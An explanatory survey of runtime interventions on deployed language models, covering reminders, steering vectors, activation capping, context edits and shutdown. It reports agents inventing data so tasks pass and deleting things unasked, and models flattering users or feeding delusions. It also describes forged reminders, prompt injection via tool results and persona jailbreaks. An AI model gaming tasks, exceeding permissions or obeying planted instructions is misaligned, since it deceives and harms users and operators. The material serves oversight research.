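# Runtime interventions on deployed AI models, from reminders to shutdown

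## Runtime interventions and what they act on

A runtime intervention is a corrective action that an operator takes while a deployed AI model is in use, without retraining it. The operator runs the service, and may be the company that trained the model or another firm that built a product on it. The models covered here are language models, which read and produce text. An operator who sees a model going wrong can add a reminder to what it reads, alter its internal activity, edit its record of the conversation, pass the request to another model, bring in a human, end the conversation, or withdraw the model from all users.

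Training shapes how a model behaves in general, but it cannot prepare the model for everything that happens after deployment, especially when the model works for long stretches on its own. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for governing such systems written largely at the bank Barclays, gives the example of a trading system that pursues profit and gradually grows more aggressive, although each step looks legitimate. Somebody has to notice the change and act while the system is running.

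### How a model produces a reply

An operator's options depend on when they step in. Before the model runs, software assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The context starts with a system message, tool definitions and standing instructions, followed by the permissions in force, a note on the working folder and finally the user's message. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight it should carry. Chat products also build their contexts in layers. Anthropic publishes a core prompt for its Claude apps, but *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports signs of further, unpublished blocks that depend on which features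 are switched on. The evidence for those blocks is the model's own description of its context, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Software then splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes an activation, a long list of numbers. Reminders and context edits change the input text, while steering changes the activations directly. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) describes the usual form of steering, in which an activation h becomes h + αw, where w is a steering vector (a direction that represents some behaviour) and α is the steering strength.

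The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, so an answer grows token by token and an operator can halt it partway through. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on stopping trained models from stating falsehoods and sorts the methods by what they alter: the evidence in the input, the internal states, the scores of candidate tokens, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision to answer at all.

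Unlike a chatbot without tools, an agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Its output may be a request to run a command or change a record. The surrounding software carries out the request, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. Bolin calls everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply a turn, and one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. A session is the whole series of turns that share one context, whether people would think of it as a conversation or a job.

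Tool calls matter because they have effects outside the text. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists seven points in an agent's loop where a control system can step in, from the forming of a plan to the sealing of the audit record. The critical point is "action commit", when the call takes effect in the outside world. The operator can block the call until then, but afterwards somebody has to compensate for it, by returning the money or restoring the file, and some actions have no such remedy. According to Tallam, most existing controls sit at this point because the tool interface is there. A check on the plan would come earlier and have more information to work with, but few agent systems have a place to attach one. Tallam's argument is architectural and has not yet been tested on live agents.

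Codex sends the whole history again with each new message, so a mistake from the third turn is still in the context at the thirtieth unless someone removes it. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is a context edit made to save space. The provider can reuse earlier computation only for the part of the history before the first change. For this reason, Codex announces a mid-session change of permissions in a new message at the end and leaves the old message unchanged. A reminder added at the end likewise takes little extra computation, while editing earlier text takes more.

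### Training, detection and intervention

A runtime intervention leaves a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes other safety measures that alter the weights or the training process, for instance by filtering the training data. Preparation blurs this distinction slightly, since an operator may need labelled examples to compute a steering vector before using it. Huang found that 32 of 44 core studies used existing components directly, while the other 12 first estimated some statistic or threshold from examples. None of the 44 retrained the underlying model.

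Changing the software around the model is also different from intervening at runtime. *Sentry* (2026), which describes a system for helping agents recover from failures, separates methods that act on the current run once it meets set criteria from methods that rebuild the agent's surrounding software based on past failures. The second kind may prevent future errors, but it doesn't help the session that is failing now.

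Every intervention needs a trigger, the signal that sets it off. Some triggers are crude, such as the turn limits and keyword filters that *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says practitioners use. A more discerning trigger is a classifier, a smaller automated system that judges whether a request, output or action falls in a defined category. Classifiers make two kinds of error. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as firing on content outside the category and a false negative as missing content inside it.

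With agents the definition gets harder to apply. Chen and colleagues count it as a false positive when the monitor interrupts a run that could have gone on to an acceptable result. Only the complete run can settle that, and the monitor has to decide on the part that has happened so far. Their answer is to let evidence build up. A rule might fire whenever the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. A running score starts at 1, and at each step the method multiplies it by

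e^(λX) / (1 − p + p·e^λ)

where X is 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it does not, p is a reference rate of firing for runs that need no help, and λ sets how far each step moves the score. The method intervenes once the score reaches 1/α, so a smaller α (a threshold here, unrelated to steering strength) demands more evidence. Take p = 0.1, λ = 1 and α = 0.05 as an illustration. Each firing multiplies the score by about 2.3, each quiet step shrinks it by about 15%, and the threshold is 20. One failed repeat does nothing; four in a row stop the run.

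Chen and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind on a small coding agent fixing real software bugs. It cut token use by 34% and raised the precision of the agent's output from 18.3% to 21.6%, but it also interrupted 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. Their mathematical guarantees cover when to intervene, not whether the chosen action helps.

Intervening when a monitor detects an error may well not help. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) chains of arithmetic, some containing a planted wrong intermediate answer. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads activations, scored a corrupted chain above a clean one more than 98% of the time, but it was close to chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong final answer. When the probe was used to trigger interventions, telling the model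 to recheck its work or having it redo the previous step made right answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones. Having the model produce several candidate next steps and using the probe to pick the one that looked least like an error worked better. On one Llama model, this corrected four answers and made none wrong, which is encouraging but a tiny count.

Near-perfect detection therefore led to results ranging from a gain to no net change, depending on the response that followed. The tasks were artificial and the models weak by current standards, so the rates may well differ elsewhere. The distinction between detecting a problem and fixing it should still hold, though, because a detector's accuracy doesn't affect what the response does. Research has concentrated on detection. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that existing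 responses center on guardrails and automated retraining, and recommends a catalogue that would match each diagnosed cause and its severity to a suitable response.

### Six properties of an intervention

Six properties are enough to compare any two interventions: what each one changes, how long it lasts, how reversible it is, how much it burdens harmless users, who can see it, and what access it needs.

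Reversibility is hard to assess. An operator can switch off a steering vector instantly, but the replies the model wrote under it stay in the context, and the model rereads them on every later turn. The burden on harmless users deserves its own column because most triggers produce false positives, and for those users the intervention has only drawbacks. Access often determines the choice of intervention before any other factor does. In Huang's comparison of representative methods, those that change the input or revise a draft need only the ability to send and receive text, methods that adjust token scores need the model's raw output scores, and steering needs hooks into the activations. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet can normally add a reminder but cannot steer the model.

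| Intervention | What it changes | How long it lasts | How reversible it is | Cost to a harmless user | Who can see it | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Text added to the context | One turn, or as long as the text stays in | Easy to drop; replies written under it remain | Usually small: a stiffer or more cautious reply | The model; the user only if the operator shows it | Text input |
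| Steering | Activations | As long as the operator applies the vector | Stops at once; replies written under it remain | From nothing to an unreadable answer | The operator; no text reveals it | Model internals |
| Context edit | Earlier text in the context | The rest of the session | Only if the operator kept the original | Lost information, repeated work | The operator; the user if told | Control of the stored context |
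| Fallback | Which model answers | One reply, or the rest of the session | Easy to switch back | A weaker answer | The user, if the product labels it | A second model and a way to route requests |
| Handoff | Who decides or replies | Until the human responds or closes the case | The model can resume; an approved action may be final | Waiting, and a stranger reading the exchange | The reviewer, and usually the user | Staff, and a way to pause the run |
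| Session termination | Whether the session can go on | Permanent for that session | A new session is possible; unfinished work may be lost | Loss of the thread and of work in progress | The user | Control of the application |
| Model withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model | Until the operator restores it | Possible, but users may have moved on | Every user loses the model | Everyone | Control of the deployment |

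The rows run roughly from mild to drastic, but the order is not strict. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, compared plain prompting with a commercial steering tool by asking two Llama models to answer exam questions in a given manner, such as humorously or formally. Steering changed the manner more than prompting did, but it also cut accuracy from 87% to 73% on the larger model and from 66% to 46% on the smaller, while prompting had no measurable effect on accuracy. Stronger steering does more damage. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a test on the model Qwen3.5-27B, with vectors meant to induce bad behaviour, in which all 313 replies were coherent at strength 1, 63 at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. Steering at strength 5 therefore leaves a user worse off than a switch to a slightly weaker model, which would still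 give a proper answer.

Steering need not be this destructive. Goyal and Daumé tested several methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that the models largely kept their general abilities. But when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, every method also made the models easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful help), a change that ordinary users would not notice.

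Stopping an agent mid-task, one of the more drastic interventions in the table, is safe only if the unfinished state is safe. Wang and colleagues, whose framework is one of several published escalation schemes for agents, point out that killing a trading agent in mid-execution may leave its positions unhedged.

### Three purposes

An operator may intervene because the model is drifting from its intended behaviour, a user is seeking dangerous help, or a user is at risk.

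Drift is a fault in the model's conduct. Wang and colleagues look for behaviour that changes while the stated goal stays the same, so they don't flag an agent that has received a new task. For coding agents, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) counts departures from the plan, unproductive repetition and stagnation as drift. Its system blocks an action that would skip a critical phase, such as testing a fix before submitting it, and lets the agent proceed with advice in milder cases. The user and operator normally both want the job finished, so a good intervention puts the model back on course and keeps as much of its work as possible.

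A request for dangerous help can be a problem even when the model is working properly, because the danger comes from the model competently doing what the user asks. Reminding it of its task would not help. The operator has to limit what this user can get, either by refusing the request or by passing it to a less capable model. But an honest person can make the same request. Anthropic notes, for example, that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. An operator who fears the worst case will therefore block many people who mean no harm, and may do so knowingly.

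When a user is at risk, an intervention has to protect the person in the conversation, and one that pushes them away can be the worst option. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes how the model can end abusive conversations but is directed not to when someone may be in imminent danger of harming themselves or others. The instructions in Anthropic's *System Prompts* cover a case where two of the purposes overlap, in which a person describes a painful experience and then asks about medications or tall buildings. Claude should withhold the information, as it would from someone dangerous, and then stay and talk about the distress. A classifier that checked only the question could correctly flag the information as something to withhold and still trigger the wrong response.

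## Reminders inserted into a running conversation

Models tend to follow their initial instructions less closely as a session gets longer. Pydantic's *System Reminders*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, calls this instruction fade. For example, a coding agent told at the start to run the tests before finishing may skip them two hundred tool calls later. A reminder addresses this by repeating the instruction shortly before the model needs it.

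### What sets a reminder off

The simplest trigger is a counter. A developer using the Pydantic toolkit writes the reminder and sets an interval, and an interval of 3 sends the reminder with the model's third, sixth and ninth requests. A request is one call to the model, so a single user message can lead to dozens. The developer can also add a condition that must hold for the reminder to be sent at each interval, and can limit how many times it is sent. Another option is a small function that inspects the run before every request and returns a reminder when one is due, such as a note after step 20 telling the model to wrap up.

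Other reminders respond to events. Anthropic's developer guide *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* suggests sending the model a notice when files change on disk, when the user switches automatic approval on or off, or when the token budget runs low. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, adds such a notice to the context when a file changes.

A counter triggers a reminder whether or not anything is wrong. A second model that reads the run can be more selective, as a classifier can. Pydantic offers two tools that use a second model. One has the model write a new summary of the goal every ten requests, even if the agent has not strayed, and the agent waits for the summary. The other has the model check whether the run is still on track and adds nothing if it is. This check normally runs alongside the agent, so it causes no delay.

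### Why the text goes at the end

An operator could instead add the instruction to the system prompt, at the start of the context, but text at the end tends to have more effect and costs less.

Language models give more weight to the beginning and end of a long context than to the middle, where most of a session's text accumulates. Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language descriptions, tested the same short piece of guidance in the system prompt and at the bottom of the context. The guidance encouraged the agent to make several tool calls at once. The agent ran 15% more tools per loop with the guidance at the bottom, according to ZenML's *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems* (2026), a case study of Replit's system. The system prompt is at the start of the context, which already gets extra weight, and this may be why the gain is modest.

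A reminder's position can also formally determine its precedence. Anthropic lets developers add a system message partway through a conversation. If instructions conflict, a later system message takes precedence over earlier ones, including the opening system prompt. The new message must come directly after a user's message or a batch of tool results and just before the model's next output. The developer could put the same words in a user message, and the model would usually follow them, but they would have only a user's authority.

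The saving comes from caching, the reuse of earlier computation, which is also why Codex announces new permissions at the end of the context. The context starts with tool definitions, followed by the system prompt and then the messages, so adding a sentence to the system prompt makes the provider reprocess the whole conversation. With an 80,000-token history, a 40-token reminder at the end adds 40 tokens of new input, while the same reminder in the system prompt means reprocessing all 80,000. Replit puts the saving at 90%, but ZenML points out that this figure compares late reminders with rewriting the system prompt at every step. The saving compared with a system prompt that never changes is unknown.

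### One turn or the rest of the session

A reminder that stays in the context goes to the model again with every later request. Copies accumulate, and some become outdated, such as a note about a token budget that has since shrunk. Deleting old copies would lose the cached work from that point on. With Anthropic's recent models, it would also invalidate the stored reasoning after the deletion, because the system checks that reasoning against the conversation that preceded it.

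Anthropic avoids this with an expiry setting. The model receives the reminder until the next user message arrives, and a batch of tool results counts as a user message. After that, the reminder stays in the stored conversation, so nothing earlier has changed, but the model no longer receives it and the operator no longer pays for it.

A reminder that expires stops working as soon as it disappears. A one-request reminder with an interval of 5 is absent from four requests out of five. Pydantic warns that such a reminder does not keep a rule in force, and recommends putting rules that always apply in the standing instructions. Notes about the next step, or about a number that changes, can expire after one request. An obligation that the model will meet several steps later should stay in the context. A lasting reminder with an interval of 10 leaves ten copies in the context after 100 requests,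 unless the developer tells the software not to add another while an identical copy is still there.

### Replit's guidance for coding agents

Replit wanted reminders because its agent was working alone for longer and small failures were compounding. Earlier models sometimes invented data to get a task to pass or deleted things without asking. *Decision-Time Guidance* (Li, Kumar and colleagues) describes the company's solution, a control layer that adds short instructions only when they apply.

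Replit's first, cruder approach was to put every potentially useful reminder at the bottom of the context. According to ZenML, reminders beyond the third or fourth helped less and sometimes made results worse. When a reminder not to use invented data appeared with three or more others, the agent obeyed it less. The reminders competed with one another and with the user's own messages.

Replit then added a classifier to select the reminders. Before each step, this fast, cheap model reads the user's messages, recent tool results and error patterns, and chooses which reminders to add, if any. The added text lasts for one step. This let Replit go from four or five fixed reminders to a bank of hundreds, which its engineers write based on failures they have seen in real use.

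Two kinds of reminder proved especially useful. If errors keep appearing in the browser's console while the agent keeps editing, a one-line notice points it to the new log and the tool that opens it. The notice doesn't include the log itself, so it adds only a few tokens. If the agent seems stuck, making circular edits or repeating failed attempts, the reminder directs it to consult a second agent, which runs on a different model and draws up a plan from a fresh context. The second agent provides most of the help, because the stuck agent's context is full of its own failed attempts and a reminder cannot remove them.

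Replit regards false positives as mostly harmless, because the model can ignore a suggestion that doesn't apply, so it sets the classifier to fire readily. Its own experience suggests a limit to this, since one irrelevant reminder may do almost no harm, but several together originally weakened the agent's compliance.

The evidence for the whole system is thin. ZenML notes that Replit reports significant improvements in planning, building, deployment and code quality without giving a baseline or a size. The 15% figure concerns one behaviour and one change of position, so it is not evidence about the classifier. The finding that extra reminders can backfire also has no numbers behind it, but it is easier to believe because a company has little reason to invent it. Replit expects the need for such guidance to shrink as models get better at noticing their own errors and following several instructions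 at once.

### The "Interruptions" proposal

A simpler scheme would repeat the operator's instructions at fixed intervals in the context, without a classifier. Rivasseau (2025) calls the repeated text "interruptions" in *LLM Reinforcement in Context*. Rivasseau's argument starts from two problems with long contexts. First, the number of training examples needed to cover every possible misuse grows exponentially with context length, so training alone cannot keep up. Second, the system prompt has a fixed length, so it makes up a smaller share of the context as the context grows.

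Let s be the length of the operator's text and l the length of the whole context. With only a system prompt, s/l falls towards zero as l grows. If the operator also inserts a reminder of length s_i every t tokens, the share becomes

s/l = s_p/l + s_i/t

where s_p is the length of the system prompt. The first term still shrinks, but the second does not depend on l, so the share never falls below s_i/t. To take an illustration, a 2,000-token system prompt makes up 1% of a 200,000-token context. A 100-token reminder every 2,000 tokens would add another 5%, and that 5% would hold however long the session ran.

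Rivasseau concludes that interruptions should give arbitrarily strong guarantees. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures only the share of the context that the instructions occupy. The proposal assumes that a larger share gives them more influence over the output, which is what the operator cares about. Replit's experience counts against that assumption, since more operator text sometimes meant less compliance. Repeating one instruction may well be safer than stacking different ones, but this needs testing. Rivasseau reports no results from any model and leaves the choice of frequency, length and wording to later research.

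Rivasseau also suggests interrupting a model's written reasoning, a more ambitious idea that is also untested. The operator would halt the output every t tokens, insert a reminder and let the model continue. Rivasseau hopes this would prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

The lack of testing matters because inserted text can do harm. In the arithmetic experiments by Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, telling a model to recheck its work ruined about as many correct answers as it fixed wrong ones. Those prompts asked for a correction and did not restate a rule, so the results don't show that interruptions would fail, but they make it hard to assume that an extra instruction can't do harm.

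### The long-conversation reminder

Reminders in a chat product have to deal with people as well as tasks, and chat has no test suite. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of its chat models, lists six reminders and warnings that the model may receive when a classifier fires or another condition is met: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. It explains the purpose of only the last. An earlier prompt from April 2026 lists the same six and describes the long-conversation reminder in a little more detail. Anthropic adds this reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions over a long conversation. Claude should follow it where it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

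In *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion piece in UX Magazine, Fitzgerald quotes parts of the reminder as it stood at publication. It told Claude never to open a reply by praising the user's question or idea: "It skips the flattery and responds directly." It also told Claude to assess theories critically instead of agreeing automatically, to give honest feedback even when it might be unwelcome, and not to reinforce a user's beliefs if it saw signs of "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality".

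Such instructions are worth repeating late in a conversation. Flattery in a single reply is a minor fault, but a model that agrees a little too readily a hundred times in a row can help someone build a false belief. Anthropic also tells Claude to stay alert to mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops. Triggering reminders by length targets the conversations where these risks are greatest, and it doesn't require a classifier to recognise a delusion.

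The reminder also reaches everyone else who has a long conversation. Fitzgerald complains that Claude would turn from a collaborator into a critic partway through ordinary work, because the reminder fired regardless of the subject or the user's expertise. According to Rivasseau, the reminders arrived every few messages and abruptly returned the model to its standard personality, which frustrated people who had spent the conversation shaping a different one. The text also appeared in the display of Claude's reasoning, so users could see that Claude had been told to look for symptoms of mental illness in them. Some conversations then turned to the reminder itself. One user whom Fitzgerald quotes said that this had happened in every recent conversation that went on long enough.

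Fitzgerald's piece is angry, and its evidence is weak. It asserts serious psychological harm without measuring any, and it doesn't establish how many users were affected. The complaints about how the reminders work are more convincing. A trigger based on length alone is bound to misfire on long, sensible conversations, and an instruction that looks like an accusation will distract anyone who reads it. Fitzgerald mainly proposes hiding such mechanisms from users, which raises a separate dispute about what users should know.

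Rivasseau draws the opposite lesson and takes the complaints as proof that the reminder works, perhaps too well. They do suggest that a reminder late in a conversation can change a model's manner. But complaints alone cannot show whether the change protected users or was an overcorrection, because a user rightly steered away from a delusion might complain in the same words as one the model had insulted for no reason.

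The reminder remains on the published list, although Rivasseau describes it as a test that ran in September and October 2025. Two lines in the surrounding prompt are relevant to the complaints. Anthropic tells Claude not to treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality. In the November 2026 prompt, it adds that Claude should avoid recounting or auditing the conversation so far when raising a concern about someone's mental health. Anthropic doesn't say that it wrote either line in response to critics.

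### Ignored reminders and forged ones

A reminder can also have no effect, because habits from training sometimes override a written rule. ZenML reports that this happens more when the rule is long, ambiguous or in conflict with another. Anthropic also trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even when they come from the operator. It therefore advises operators to state what has changed, for instance that the token budget is now lower, and to avoid orders such as "ignore what the user said".

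The model also has to judge whether a reminder is real. In the chat app, reminders arrive at the end of the user's message, where users can type fake ones with tags that claim to come from the company. To guard against this, Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions or ask it to act against its values, so a tag that does either deserves suspicion. Forgers can then gain little, because the only fake reminders likely to work are those that make Claude more careful.

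This rule suits a company whose reminders only add restrictions, but other operators sometimes need to relax them. Anthropic's guide for developers describes a mode in which a late system message gives the agent standing permission to use an expensive capability, with a short refresher every several turns. The protection in that case has to come from the system role, which users cannot write in. It fails if the operator copies a web page or a tool's output into a system message, because the model will then treat a stranger's text as the operator's instructions. Pydantic applies the same caution to reminders that a second model writes. Its software sends them as user text, after a fixed note saying that a model wrote them and that they rank below the operator's instructions and the user's request.

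Models can also be too suspicious of inserted messages. Tool results are a common route for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read. Anthropic has trained two of its smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, to resist this attack, and as a result they can mistake a genuine system message right after a tool result for planted text and ignore it. The company advises developers using these models to put a user's late message in a user turn, separate from any notice of their own. The models would be especially likely to make this mistake with a warning that a tool result looks like an injected instruction, because the warning has to appear right next to the suspicious text.

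People outside the company find it hard to tell whether a reminder was inserted. In *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders*, usize (2026) sent Claude a greeting spelled backwards to see whether it would trip a safeguard. Claude's displayed reasoning mentioned that an ethics reminder seemed to have fired, but in its next message Claude denied that such reminders existed. This would fit a reminder that lasts for one turn, though usize concedes that Claude may have invented it. Claude mentioned the reminder before anyone had asked, which usize takes as some evidence that it was real. But the published prompt for that model already contained the name ethics_reminder, so Claude could have picked it up there without receiving a reminder.

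### Reminders addressed to the user

A reminder can address the person instead of the model, for example by suggesting a break after a long session. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, and it works only if the person chooses to act. Such a reminder is also easy to confuse with a message the model produces unprompted. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had been telling users to go to sleep, and that nobody had settled why. One suggestion was that a nearly full context makes the model more likely to use phrases that end a conversation, such as "good night". If so, the advice depends on the amount of text in the context and is unrelated to how tired the person is. An operator who wants people to take breaks would do better to show a notice on a timer, because the trigger is known and the operator can compare users who see the notice with users who don't.

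## Steering vectors and how strongly to apply them

Unlike a reminder, steering doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but the operator has to build a steering vector and choose how strongly to apply it. Researchers have a fairly standard method for building the vector. Choosing the strength is harder, because steering has no effect if it's too weak and ruins the text if it's too strong.

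### Building a steering vector

Suppose an operator wants to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes the usual recipe for a trait like this:

1. Another model writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging sycophancy and one discouraging it. The target model answers questions under both.
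2. At a chosen layer, the operator records the activations for each answer and averages them over the answer's tokens.
3. The operator averages the results within each group and subtracts. The steering vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average for the sycophantic answers and μ₋ the average for the others.
4. While the model generates text, software replaces each activation h at that layer with h' = h + αv. A positive steering strength α makes the model more sycophantic and a negative one makes it less so.

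An answer's activations also reflect its subject and wording. If both groups of answers are to the same questions, most of these other differences cancel in the subtraction and the trait remains. Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. If sycophantic answers average (4, 1) and the others average (1, 1), then v = (3, 0). With α = −0.5, an activation of (5, 2) becomes (3.5, 2). The second number has the same average in both groups, so steering doesn't change it.

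A few hundred examples can be enough to build a steering vector. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours from 200 examples each, and found that vectors made from more examples tolerated stronger steering. They also found that the width of the gap between the two groups had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how well the vector worked, so an operator has to try a vector out to learn how good it is.

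The best layer also has to be found by testing. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested steering at every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering worked best at layers 11 to 16 of 32 in the two Llama models and the Mistral model, but at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in the Qwen model. At the settings Raj chose, the vectors raised the average probability of the desired answer by 12.4 percentage points on new questions. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the gain depends on the vectors' direction and not just on disturbing the model.

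### Constant addition and capping

The formula h' = h + αv moves every activation by the same amount, including when the model is behaving well. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, published in January, propose activation capping, which acts only when the activation falls short of a threshold τ:

h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, and h·v, the projection of h on v, measures how far the activation extends in that direction. If τ = 5 and the projection is 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is instead 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) is 0 and the activation doesn't change. Adding 3v every time would also raise the 2 to 5, but it would raise the 7 to 10.

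Despite the name "capping", τ is a floor in this version. An operator who wants to limit a trait can replace min with max, which makes τ a ceiling. In both versions, the projection determines whether a correction is applied and how large it is, so capping needs no separate classifier.

### The Assistant Axis

Chat models learn in training to play a character, the helpful assistant. To see how firmly they stay in it, Lu and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 other roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for every role. After a judge model removed answers that didn't express the role, the researchers averaged the activations for each role, using the method described above.

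They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles such as reviewer and analyst at the other, with the default assistant very near the analyst end. They therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average for all the roles that the model fully played. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to identify as the character it was told to play. When prompted to act as an economist, Qwen normally replied that it was a language model, but when steered it described being born in São Paulo.

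Lu and colleagues tested which conversations move a model along the axis by having three other AI models play the user for up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each subject. The target models stayed in the assistant's range when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Users typically caused this drift by disclosing something painful or pressing the model to describe its own experience.

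The model's position on the axis seems to depend mainly on the user's latest message, although the term "drift" suggests a slow slide. That message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A few ordinary how-to questions could bring the model back to the assistant's range. In one conversation, Qwen had agreed to play a broker of insider information and was answering unethical questions. After several harmless requests for explanations, it returned to that range and then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

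A model's position on the axis moderately predicts harm. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often its second reply helped with a harmful request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Harm also depends on the role itself, since a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, even though both roles take it about as far from the assistant end.

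To set τ, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 answers from the role-play stage and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It is also close to the default assistant's average projection. They don't discuss this, but if ordinary replies scatter evenly around that average, about half of them fall below τ and get at least a small push, so capping would be active in normal use as well as in emergencies. Capping a single layer did little, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

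With these settings, harmful replies to 1,100 jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not get worse. All the jailbreaks gave the model a persona, which is the kind of attack that steering along this axis should stop. Without steering, they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so after a 60% cut roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed.

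The case studies are closer to what a chat operator worries about. One simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of mind in Qwen, and mentioned that their family was concerned. The unsteered model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed user who spoke of leaving the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping on, Qwen gave hedged replies that nudged the user towards healthier behaviour, and Llama's replies identified the signs of serious distress. The researchers don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to handle a person at risk.

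The method probably works somewhat less well than these results suggest. Lu and colleagues chose the percentile and layers by comparing scores on the jailbreaks and benchmarks, then checked that setting on the case studies instead of a fresh set of prompts. The users were simulated, and none of the models was a frontier model or had reasoning switched on. The finding that coding keeps a model in character may also depend on session length, since fifteen turns of coding help may be too few for drift to appear. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long sessions with coding agents, covers 23 models from 10 organisations and reports substantial drift in some of them.

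### Choosing the strength

Steering strengths from different studies are hard to compare because the same α moves an activation further if v is longer, and has less effect in a layer where activations are larger. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. In any model, a value of 0.2 means that the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation.

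*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effects of increasing α mathematically in a simplified model and checks the predictions on eleven real models. As α increases, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target behaviour peak earlier than related ones, so there is a range of α in which the target behaviour becomes more likely and the output is still varied. Beyond that range, a few tokens dominate. In the limit, the output depends only on v and not on the prompt, which is why very strong steering produces the same kind of nonsense whatever the user asks.

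They also derived that, when α is small, steering raises cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, in proportion to α². Halving a small α therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter. The damage is never zero on average, though scores on a particular benchmark may not drop and may even improve slightly, as some did under capping.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a two-step rule from this analysis. The operator first finds the largest strength at which the model shows no clear degeneration, such as a few tokens crowding out the rest or replies that ignore the prompt. Then, between zero and that maximum, the operator picks the strength that produces the most target behaviour while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

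Under this rule, an operator who tries many strengths and keeps the best performer is still partly selecting for luck, so the quality loss may be larger on new data. Raj's procedure addresses this by separating selection from confirmation. For each behaviour, one set of examples builds the vector and another selects the layer. Raj then tries strengths from −2 to 2 and measures accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. A strength is allowed only if the worse end of a 95% confidence interval for the loss stays within the budget on all three. Raj takes the allowed strength with the largest effect, freezes it and tests it on questions that played no part in the choice. If the setting fails this test, Raj does not search for another.

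Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering gave 56 cases:

| Accuracy loss allowed | Cases where no steering was the best choice | Cases with steering | Steered cases that passed on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass, a setting had to keep both its effect on behaviour and its accuracy. The average effect barely changed, from 0.125 during selection to 0.124 on new data. Under the tightest budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 kept the loss of accuracy within the permitted limit. Raj acknowledges that some of the settings that failed may be harmless, because the test was cautious and had too few questions to clear them. Even so, an operator who reported only the selection results would have been wrong about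 most of the 24 settings.

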